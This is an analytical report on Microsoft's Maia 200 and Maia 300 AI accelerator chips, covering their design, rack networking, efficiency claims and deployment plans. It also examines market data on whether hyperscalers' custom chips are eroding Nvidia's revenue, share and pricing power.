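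The delay in design may have sped up installation. While engineers wait for a chip, they can test software in simulation and prepare the racks, which would help to explain how Microsoft had models running within days of the first chips' arrival. The whole period from first design to volume production is a better measure of how quickly Microsoft can respond to a new kind of model, because faster installation doesn't make up for time lost in design.

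The launch fits the revised schedule. Chips take months to manufacture, package and test, so TSMC must have made the first ones in 2025, even if volume production came later. The delay still hurt Microsoft commercially, because a mid-2025 launch would have put Maia 200 well ahead of Amazon's Trainium3, and it instead launched eight weeks after Trainium3.

The Information's sources were probably too pessimistic in expecting Braga to fall well short of Nvidia's Blackwell. On paper, Maia 200 matches the original Blackwell GPU in FP4 and FP8 and has seven eighths of its memory bandwidth, while using much less power. It does fall well short in BF16, at about half Blackwell's speed. The sources may also have been thinking of performance on real models, for which Microsoft has published no comparison.

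### How Microsoft built Maia 300

Maia 300 looks less cautious than the kind of design The Information described in July 2025. Microsoft replaced Maia 200's single large die with several smaller ones, called chiplets, joined in one package. Deutscher lists four computing chiplets, two that move data in and out of the accelerator, and one that controls power and collects diagnostic data.

Microsoft had good reason to split the die. Maia 200's die was already near the maximum size, so a chip with more circuitry needed either a denser manufacturing process or more dies. Smaller dies are also less likely to contain a flaw. If there were one flaw per 1,000 mm², for example, about 44% of 820 mm² dies would have none, compared with 82% of 200 mm² dies.

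Chiplets also let Microsoft mix manufacturing processes. TSMC makes the computing chiplets with its 2-nanometer N2P process. Reuters' *Microsoft plans huge deployment of its own AI chips* (2026) reports that other chiplets use cheaper 3-nanometer technology for functions such as moving data off the processor. Reuters contrasts this with Nvidia's use of "one massive computing chip", although Nvidia's B300 already has two dies.

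The drawback of this approach is that a computing chiplet takes longer to reach an HBM stack on the far side of the package than the one beside it. Peddie calls this a move from a uniform to a non-uniform memory organization, in which software has to place data near the circuits that will use it. Kernel writers who tuned their schedules for Maia 200's four clusters will therefore have to learn another layout, and the Triton compiler will have to account for it.

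Microsoft also changed the network in a way that addresses Maia 200's main limitation. A tray still holds four chips, but direct links now join them only in pairs. Six switch chips connect all 96 accelerators in the rack, and a second tier of optical switches joins up to 128 racks, or 12,288 accelerators, into what Microsoft calls a superpod. According to Deutscher, the network can adjust how it divides bandwidth between traffic within racks and traffic between racks, whereas on Maia 200, 20 of each chip's 28 ports always lead to the same three neighbors.

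Peddie writes that tensor parallelism stays inside a Maia 300 rack, while expert and pipeline parallelism can span several racks. On Maia 200, the natural group for tensor parallelism was a tray of four chips. If the new switches are fast enough, an operator could split each layer of a model over many more chips and answer individual users faster. Prefill and decode chips can also exchange KV caches over the same network, and a scheduler can use a spare rack elsewhere in the superpod without changing the kernels.

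### Seven times the output per rack

Microsoft claims that a Maia 300 rack produces up to seven times the output of a Maia 200 rack. The new rack holds twice as many chips, so this comes to up to 3.5 times per chip. The specifications account for most of that increase. In the running example, a Maia 200 chip serves a 70 GB model to 140 users with 1 GB of KV cache each, and produces at most 4,700 tokens per second at 30 milliseconds per token. A Maia 300 has room for 218 such users. It can read its entire memory in 16 milliseconds, so each user would get 62 tokens per second and the chip would produce about 13,600 in total, 2.9 times as many as Maia 200.

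The example also shows that the chip's limit has shifted from memory bandwidth towards memory capacity. Maia 300 could read 540 GB in 30 milliseconds, but it holds only 288 GB. Microsoft can use the spare time to answer faster, or it can shrink the stored data so that more conversations fit.

Maia 300 has hardware for shrinking data. Peddie reports that it supports an enhanced version of MXFP4 and storage formats of less than three bits per number, which the chip converts as it reads them. If a narrower format halved the KV caches in the example, 436 users would fit and the chip's limit would double to about 27,000 tokens per second. The 3.5-fold gain is therefore plausible for some workloads, even if the chip uses its bandwidth no more efficiently. But MXFP4 already reduces some models' accuracy, and formats below three bits can represent even fewer distinct values.

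Nobody outside Microsoft can check the claim yet, and Peddie describes the announcement as "a plan with specifications attached". Borkar and Dighe's post includes a picture of a prototype, so some hardware existed by October, but there were no production racks.

Microsoft's figures for the Maia 300 rack also help to estimate the power draw of a Maia 200 rack, which is missing from the record. Microsoft says a Maia 300 rack draws up to 167 kilowatts and delivers more than 2.5 times Maia 200's performance per watt. If that figure and the sevenfold gain describe the same workload, a Maia 200 rack draws at least 167 × 2.5 ÷ 7, or about 60 kilowatts, which is about 1,240 watts per chip. That is a little below the 1,450 watts assumed earlier.

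Reuters gives 142 kilowatts for a rack of 72 Nvidia GB300 GPUs, or 1,970 watts per GPU. By these numbers, Maia 200 racks have about 7% more FP4 speed, 39% more memory bandwidth and 61% more FP8 speed per watt than GB300 racks. Maia 200 therefore still seems more power-efficient when the rest of the rack is included, though only slightly at FP4.

Maia 300 will be harder to fit into older buildings than Maia 200. Liquid removes more than 80% of its heat, and Microsoft again offers a heat exchanger unit for air-cooled data centers. With that unit, ten Maia 300 racks would leave up to 1.7 megawatts of heat for the building's air conditioning to remove, compared with about 0.6 megawatts for ten Maia 200 racks.

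### The claim of 40% more tokens per megawatt

Microsoft expects Maia 300 to produce 40% more tokens per megawatt than "leading GPU-based systems". Reuters noted that Microsoft didn't name those systems, and InfoQ reports that practitioners have questioned the claim. Microsoft doesn't appear to have published the baseline, model or response speed the claim is based on.

Microsoft's other efficiency claims offer a clue to the baseline. It has published three figures for how much more work Maia 200 does per watt than other hardware. The Straits Times reports that the most recent, up to 1.7 times for features in Teams and Copilot, was also a comparison with leading GPU-based systems. Since Maia 300 is supposed to be 2.5 times as efficient as Maia 200, its lead over the same hardware should be larger still:

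| Claim for Maia 200 in 2026 | Gain per watt | Implied gain for Maia 300 | Implied gain divided by 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| August, engineers' paper | 1.18 times | 2.9 times | 2.1 |
| July, MAI models | 1.4 times | 3.5 times | 2.5 |
| October, Teams and Copilot | Up to 1.7 times | 4.3 times | 3.0 |

Microsoft claims that Maia 300 is only 1.4 times as efficient as the GPUs it was compared with. If the workloads are similar, those GPUs must be two to three times as efficient as the hardware Microsoft compared with Maia 200. Nvidia's Rubin is the obvious candidate, because Maia 300 will compete with that generation in 2027.

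Memory bandwidth supports the same conclusion. A Maia 300 rack has 10.3 TB/s per kilowatt, two and a half times the 4.1 of a GB300 rack. A chip with that much more bandwidth should beat the GB300 by more than 40% in decode. Nvidia's Rubin is a closer match to Maia 300. Both have 288 GB of memory, and Deutscher puts Maia 300's bandwidth about 20% below Rubin's, which implies roughly 22 TB/s for Rubin.

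A 40% lead over Rubin would be a strong result for Maia 300, but the same lead over the GB300 would leave it far behind Rubin, Nvidia's current product. *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026) reports Nvidia's own measurements, in which a Rubin rack delivered up to 30 times the throughput per megawatt of a GB300 rack on agentic coding. In this workload, a model works through many steps and rereads a growing record of what it has done. If Maia 300 were only 1.4 times as efficient as the GB300 on agentic coding, Rubin would be up to 21 times as efficient as Maia 300.

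Nvidia's figure is also a best case. A 30-fold gap between consecutive generations most likely comes from comparing them at a response speed that the older system can barely reach, where it can serve very few users at once. The gap should be much smaller at a slower speed. Microsoft's 40% might also grow, shrink or disappear at a different speed.

### The plan for 2027

Microsoft plans "multi-gigawatt deployments" of Maia 300 starting in 2027, and Reuters reports that it could deploy more than a million of the chips that year. Two months earlier, The Next Web's *Microsoft is ordering 300,000+ Maia 300 AI chips from TSMC* (2026), relaying a report by The Information, described talks about more than 300,000 chips for delivery in 2027. Capacity for over a million was then a longer-term ambition that component shortages might limit.

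The power of a Maia 300 rack shows which number fits the public plan:

| Maia 300 chips | Racks | Superpods | Power of the racks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | 3,125 | 24 | 0.5 GW |
| 1,000,000 | 10,417 | 81 | 1.7 GW |
| 1,150,000 | 11,979 | 94 | 2.0 GW |

"Multi-gigawatt" should mean at least two gigawatts, which takes more than a million chips. An order of 300,000 would provide only a quarter of that. Either Microsoft secured far more capacity between August and October, or the deployments will be spread over several years. Both are consistent with the wording, since Microsoft promised only that the deployments would start in 2027, and Reuters qualified the figure of a million chips with "potentially".

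Supply is the most obvious obstacle. A million chips need eight million stacks of HBM4, a new generation of memory that Nvidia also uses for Rubin. The Next Web reports that TSMC's capacity for advanced packaging, the step that joins dies and memory, is tight through 2027. Money is less of a constraint. At an illustrative $40,000 per chip, including its share of the server and network, a million would cost $40 billion, and Microsoft expects to spend more than $175 billion on capital projects in 2026.

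The programme's history is another reason for caution. Maia 100 had little visible use, and Maia 200 missed its internal schedule by at least six months. Maia 300 combines chiplets, a new manufacturing process, a new generation of memory and a redesigned network, and a fault in any of them could delay the whole system. A delay as long as Maia 200's would push a deployment planned for the second half of 2027 into 2028. But Microsoft now has a chip in production, working software and a team that has brought one Maia generation into its data centers.

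The scale would be new for Microsoft but not for the industry. Anthropic alone has deals to use a million Amazon and Google chips, according to The Next Web. Google and Amazon can spread their design costs over such customers. Microsoft doesn't intend to rent out Maia capacity for now, according to *报道：微软明年将大规模部署自研AI芯片，目标推理效率提升40%*, 李's Chinese summary of a Bloomberg report. Rani Borkar, who runs Microsoft's data center hardware business, said the company's own AI services were already big enough and that it wanted to serve itself first.

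Under that policy, Microsoft must generate enough work for a million chips by itself. 李 writes that Nvidia's GPUs still provide most of Microsoft's inference capacity, so there is plenty of work to move to Maia. Microsoft hasn't said what share it will move.

### TSMC and OpenAI

TSMC has manufactured all three Maia chips and also makes Nvidia's GPUs. Maia can therefore make Microsoft less dependent on Nvidia's designs and prices, but when manufacturing capacity is short, the two companies still compete for the same production lines.

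OpenAI, whose models Microsoft runs on Maia 200, now has its own inference chip, Jalapeño. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s 700W Jalapeño ASIC outpaces 1,400W Nvidia flagship GPU* reports that OpenAI developed it with the chip company Broadcom. OpenAI claims up to 1.9 times the throughput per kilowatt of Nvidia's GPU and 3.6 times lower latency. Jalapeño uses 700 watts, about the same as Maia 200.

Microsoft may be able to use some of that work. Nadella told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that Microsoft had access to OpenAI's chip and system designs, and that the only OpenAI intellectual property it lacked was for consumer hardware. Microsoft could build OpenAI's designs for its own data centers or borrow parts of them for later Maia chips. It isn't clear whether Maia 300 uses any part of those designs. The two companies announced their chips less than four months apart, so Microsoft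 had probably settled most of Maia 300's design before Jalapeño was finished.

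## Market data: are hyperscalers' chips weakening Nvidia?

When Microsoft announced Maia 200, some analysts expected custom chips from Microsoft, Amazon and Google to erode Nvidia's dominance. Introl, a data center services company, claims in *The Custom Silicon Inflection Point* that in 2026 such chips "became production-scale alternatives to NVIDIA's GPU monopoly". Ten days before the Maia announcement, TechInsights raised its forecast for custom accelerators in *Narrative* (2026) because Google and Amazon planned more capacity. In *AI Server Compute ASIC Shipments to Triple by 2027*, Counterpoint Research expects shipments of custom chips to pass those of data center GPUs in 2028.

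"Dominance" can refer to three different things in this debate:

- Revenue is the money customers pay Nvidia. It can rise while rivals grow even faster.
- Share is Nvidia's part of all the AI computing power sold in a given period.
- Pricing power is Nvidia's ability to charge far more than its chips cost to make. The best public measure of it is gross margin, the percentage of revenue left after production costs.

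### Revenue and gross margin

Nvidia's revenue growth has sped up since custom chips became a substantial business. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter ending 25 October 2026, up 103% from a year earlier. Revenue had grown 62% the year before, according to NVIDIA (2025). Data centers accounted for about 93% of the latest quarter's revenue, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026).

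| Quarter ending | Revenue | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | $35.1 billion | 74.6% |
| July 2025 | $46.7 billion | 72.4% |
| October 2025 | $57.0 billion | 73.4% |
| July 2026 | $96.2 billion | 75.0% |
| October 2026 | $115.8 billion | 74.8% |
| January 2027 (forecast) | $130 billion | 71–72% |

The table leaves out the quarter to April 2025, when the margin dropped to about 61%. The US had blocked exports of H20, a chip Nvidia made for China, and Nvidia had to write off its H20 inventory. The margin otherwise stayed within three points through October 2026, so there is no sign that competition forced Nvidia into broad price cuts.

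Nvidia's forecast for the January quarter is weaker than it looks. The quarter has an extra week, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's filing. Revenue per week would rise only about 4%, and gross profit per week would stay roughly flat.

A lower margin could be an early sign of price pressure, but it could also come from higher costs. If a GPU sells for $40,000 and costs $10,000 to make, the margin is 75%. That margin falls to 71.5% if the production cost rises by $1,400, or if Nvidia cuts the price by about $4,900. The cost explanation has some support, since Nvidia's managers were already warning in November 2025 of rising prices for memory and other parts, according to Alpha Spread's *NVIDIA Corp*.

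Some concessions also may not show up in gross margin. Nvidia invests in AI companies, and an investment in a customer can work much like a discount without lowering GPU prices.

### Nvidia's share of computing power

*AI Chip Sales*, from the research group Epoch AI, estimates how many AI chips each large designer sells. It converts these counts into H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak 8-bit speed by that of Nvidia's H100. A B300 counts as about 2.5 H100s and a TPU v7 as 2.3. Maia 200 would count as 2.6 on the same basis.

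The table below shows shares based on Epoch AI's estimates for each chip. In March 2026, Epoch AI cut its estimate for Amazon's Trainium2 from about 2.5 million chips to 1.4 million, according to its *Changelog*. The table uses the lower count and assumes that Amazon received equal numbers in the two quarters of each half-year.

| | Computing power, January–March 2025 | Computing power, July–September 2025 | Number of chips, July–September 2025 | Spending on chips, July–September 2025 |
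|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 66% | 64% | 42% | 79% |
| Google | 17% | 21% | 32% | 7% |
| Amazon | 6% | 6% | 13% | 3% |
| AMD and Huawei | 11% | 9% | 13% | 12% |

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's share of computing power fell by two percentage points in six months. This drop is too small to prove a decline, because most of Epoch AI's estimates could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction.

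Nvidia sold fewer than half of the chips but earned almost four fifths of the revenue. Counterpoint's forecast of chip numbers could therefore come true while Nvidia still earns most of the industry's revenue. By Epoch AI's count, Google and Amazon together were already close to Nvidia and AMD in the third quarter of 2025, with 1.1 million chips against 1.15 million.

Another source supports the spending figure. TechInsights put the market for AI processors at $58 billion in the third quarter of 2025. Nvidia's revenue from computing products was $43.0 billion in the quarter to October, according to Constellation Research's *Nvidia's Q3 stellar as data center revenue up 66%*. This gives Nvidia a share of about 74%, although the two periods differ by a month. Introl's figure of over 90% looks too high.

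Peak 8-bit speed also leaves out memory bandwidth. Epoch AI now publishes an index that includes memory and communication between chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that capacity for agentic inference grew 4.6 times in a year by this index, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6 times. Nvidia's share of useful inference capacity could therefore be higher or lower than its share in the table.

### How revenue can double while share falls

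The market is growing so fast that Nvidia can lose share while its sales boom. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) reports that the computing power sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024.

Suppose that chipmakers sell 100 units of computing power in one quarter, and that Nvidia supplies 64 of them. A year later the market has grown to 250 units, and Nvidia's revenue has doubled. Its share now depends on what happened to its price per unit:

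| Nvidia's price per unit | Units Nvidia sells | Nvidia's share |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 128 | 51% |
| 20% lower | 160 | 64% |

The same doubling of revenue is compatible with a loss of 13 points and with no loss at all.

The first row is probably closer to what happened between mid-2025 and mid-2026. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia had recorded no sales of Rubin by July 2026. Nvidia was still selling mainly Blackwell chips, and Epoch AI estimates that the B300's price is 16% higher than the B200's, although both have the same 8-bit speed in the data. Nvidia's price per unit is therefore unlikely to have fallen by 20%. But the market's growth factor of 2.5 is an average since 2024. The market may have grown more slowly in the past year, and if it only doubled, Nvidia kept its share.

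### The business in custom chips

Google has by far the largest custom chip business of the three hyperscalers. Broadcom turns Google's designs into finished chips and orders them from TSMC. *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026. Their total computing power was twice that of the previous quarter's shipments and about 2.5 times that of shipments in the third quarter of 2025. Nvidia's data center revenue grew 2.1 times over roughly the same year.

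Google also sells TPUs to other companies. SemiAnalysis reported that Anthropic wanted at least a million, which Google and Anthropic confirmed in October 2025. It also named Meta as a large customer. In April 2026 Anthropic signed up for more, and City AM's *Broadcom tightens grip on AI infrastructure with Anthropic, Google deal* reports that it will get about 3.5 gigawatts of TPU capacity from 2027. That is enough for about 1.8 million chips, assuming each needs twice TPU v7's power draw to allow for the rest of the data center.

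Google Cloud head Thomas Kurian told investors in September that the company's TPU sales business was twice the size of its nearest hyperscaler rival's, according to ServerNews' *Google опережает ближайшего конкурента по продажам ИИ-ускорителей вдвое* (2026). The rival is presumably Amazon.

Amazon said in February 2026 that it had 1.4 million Trainium2 chips in place, all reserved by customers. They are equivalent to about 940,000 H100s. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives a rough guess that Anthropic uses 60 to 90% of them. Amazon's revenue from renting out Trainium2 grew 150% from the second quarter of 2025 to the third, but it's hard to compare with Nvidia's without a dollar figure. The 1.4 million chips cost Amazon about $5.6 billion, if SemiAnalysis is right that each one costs it about $4,000.

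Broadcom's revenue is one measure of the size of the custom chip business. Its AI chip revenue, which includes networking chips, reached $16.7 billion in the quarter to July 2026, more than three times the figure a year earlier, according to the investor site TIKR. If custom accelerators still made up 65 to 70% of the total, as they did in 2024 and 2025, they brought in $11 to $12 billion. Broadcom expects AI chip revenue of $21.7 billion in the following quarter, according to Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*. Its customers also include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

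Nvidia's data center revenue in almost the same quarter was $89.0 billion, up 117% from a year earlier, according to NVIDIA's *Quarterly Results* (2026). Nvidia added about $48 billion and Broadcom about $11 billion. But Nvidia's share of the two companies' combined sales fell from at least 88% to 84%, because Broadcom grew faster from a smaller base.

Microsoft is almost certainly in third place. Epoch AI tracks the largest designers of AI chips and does not include Maia. Cloud Wars' unconfirmed figure of "tens of thousands" allows a rough comparison:

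| Chip | Number | Period | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's TPUs | 800,000 | July–September 2026 | 2,000,000 |
| Amazon's Trainium2 | 1,400,000 | Total to February 2026 | 940,000 |
| Maia 200 | 50,000 (assumed) | Total to autumn 2026 | 130,000 |

At that number, all the Maia 200 chips Microsoft has installed would equal about six days of Google's TPU shipments.

### Why custom chips might weaken Nvidia

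Inference is easier to move away from Nvidia than training or research, because an operator can tune a few heavily used models for its own chip. Introl estimates that inference makes up two thirds of all AI computing, so most of the market could in principle move.

Nvidia also depends on a few very large buyers. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. All of them except Oracle design their own accelerators.

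Nvidia's latest results contain some evidence that hyperscalers are already buying less from it than they otherwise would. They accounted for $60.1 billion of its data center revenue in the October 2026 quarter. Sales to all other data center customers, such as specialized AI clouds and industrial companies, rose 195% to $47.5 billion. Sales to hyperscalers must therefore have risen only about 71%, and their share of data center revenue fell from 69% to 56%. This would be expected if hyperscalers were replacing some GPUs with their own chips.

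The difference in growth could also have other causes. Hyperscalers rent some of their GPUs from specialized AI clouds, and those GPUs count as purchases by the faster-growing group. When chips are scarce, Nvidia can choose whom to supply, and it may prefer customers that don't compete with it.

The price gap explains why hyperscalers would want to switch. Epoch AI estimates that Google pays Broadcom about $12,000 for a TPU v7, while Nvidia's B300 costs about $43,000 and is only 8% faster at 8-bit arithmetic. The TPU figure excludes Google's own design costs. Broadcom's margin on TPUs is probably around 60%, so Google still pays a large markup, though a much smaller one than Nvidia's customers pay.

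To get the third quarter's TPU computing power from Nvidia's B300s instead, Google and its customers would have needed about 790,000 of them and paid $34 billion. That is nearly a third of Nvidia's data center revenue in the October quarter. If Nvidia could have made those sales, an investor who looks only at its growing revenue would miss the loss.

A custom chip can also help its owner negotiate lower prices on the GPUs it still buys. SemiAnalysis argues that TPUs are so cost-effective that buyers benefit "even before turning one on", because they can threaten to switch. A 5% discount on a $10 billion order would save $500 million, half the cost of the design program assumed in the earlier example. Counterpoint also expects custom chips to give hyperscalers more leverage, but warns of the software work they require.

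The threat has to be credible, however. Google's is, because outside companies have ordered millions of TPUs. Microsoft's threat was weak while it had only Maia 100, and Maia 200 should have made it stronger. But Nvidia's steady margin suggests that any discounts up to October 2026 were small, went to only a few customers, or took some form other than lower prices.

### Why they might not

As long as buyers want more chips than the industry can make, they may use custom chips in addition to Nvidia's, not in place of them. Suppose Microsoft wants 100,000 accelerators and Nvidia can deliver only 80,000. If Microsoft also installs 10,000 Maia chips, it will still take all 80,000 GPUs. Even if it took fewer, another customer would buy the rest. Nvidia would lose sales only once supply caught up with demand. Epoch AI wrote in November 2026 that demand still exceeded supply, and Microsoft's Hood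 had said in January that demand exceeded Microsoft's own capacity.

This also weakens the $34 billion estimate. Nvidia probably couldn't have delivered another 790,000 B300s in a single quarter.

The argument is strongest if the shortage is in Nvidia's own production. If Microsoft is instead short of electricity or buildings, every megawatt it gives to Maia is unavailable for GPUs. Microsoft would then buy fewer GPUs, though Nvidia might still sell them to other customers.

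Custom chips and GPUs also compete for the same parts. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for a separate dataset on chip components estimates how much of the world's advanced chip manufacturing, HBM and packaging capacity goes to Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. All four companies use CoWoS, TSMC's advanced packaging process, as do Broadcom's largest designs. Those Broadcom designs have room for up to 12 stacks of HBM, according to Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026).

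Hyperscalers' chips and Nvidia's GPUs share some parts, which limits how quickly hyperscalers can expand production of their own chips and so protects Nvidia. But if HBM is the scarcest part, each custom chip reduces the number of GPUs that Nvidia can make. Four Maia 200 chips use 864 GB of HBM, the same amount as three B300s.

Nvidia is well prepared to compete for parts and manufacturing capacity. Its commitments to buy them rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in the October quarter. The new total is about 13 times its production costs for the quarter. Smaller buyers such as Microsoft's Maia team have to find capacity that Nvidia hasn't reserved. If demand fell, the commitments would become a burden because Nvidia would still have to pay for them.

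Microsoft's purchases are further evidence that hyperscalers aren't simply replacing Nvidia's chips with their own. Nadella said in January that the company would keep using Nvidia's and AMD's chips, and Azure was among the first clouds to receive Nvidia's Rubin racks, according to secwatch.observer. McCallion interprets Guthrie's October plan as a move away from Nvidia for at least some of Microsoft's AI systems, but notes that Guthrie doesn't say so explicitly.

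These accounts are compatible. If Microsoft raised its purchases of Nvidia GPUs from 100,000 to 150,000 a year and added 50,000 Maia chips, Nvidia would sell Microsoft 50% more GPUs, but its share of Microsoft's new chips would fall from 100% to 75%.

Nvidia's managers don't expect custom chips to stop its growth soon. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026) reports that in November they raised their forecast for revenue growth in fiscal 2028 (roughly February 2027 to January 2028) to about 75%, which implies revenue of about $740 billion. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, says in CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* that Google's new TPU 8i is comparable to Nvidia's Rubin or better. Both companies have a commercial interest in these claims.

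### What market data can show about Maia 200

Any sales Nvidia has lost to Maia 200 are too small to show up in its results. One Maia 200 does about 82% of a B300's decode work, according to the earlier estimate from specifications. If Microsoft has 50,000 of them and would otherwise have bought B300s at $43,000 each, Nvidia has lost about $1.8 billion in sales. With 90,000 chips, the loss would be $3.2 billion, spread over several quarters. Nvidia's forecast for a single quarter has a margin of 3% either way, or $3.9 billion.

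Nvidia's reported hyperscale revenue combines Microsoft's purchases with those of other large cloud companies, so it doesn't show how much Microsoft buys. Epoch AI estimates how much computing power Microsoft owns, but its figures cover only chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei, so they don't show how much of Microsoft's capacity comes from Maia.

Maia 300 could noticeably reduce Nvidia's revenue if Microsoft deploys a million of the chips in 2027, which Reuters considers possible. If each chip replaced one GPU at an illustrative price of $50,000, Nvidia would lose $50 billion, or about 7% of the revenue its growth forecast implies. Even a loss that large would be hard to attribute to Maia without knowing how many GPUs Microsoft would otherwise have bought.
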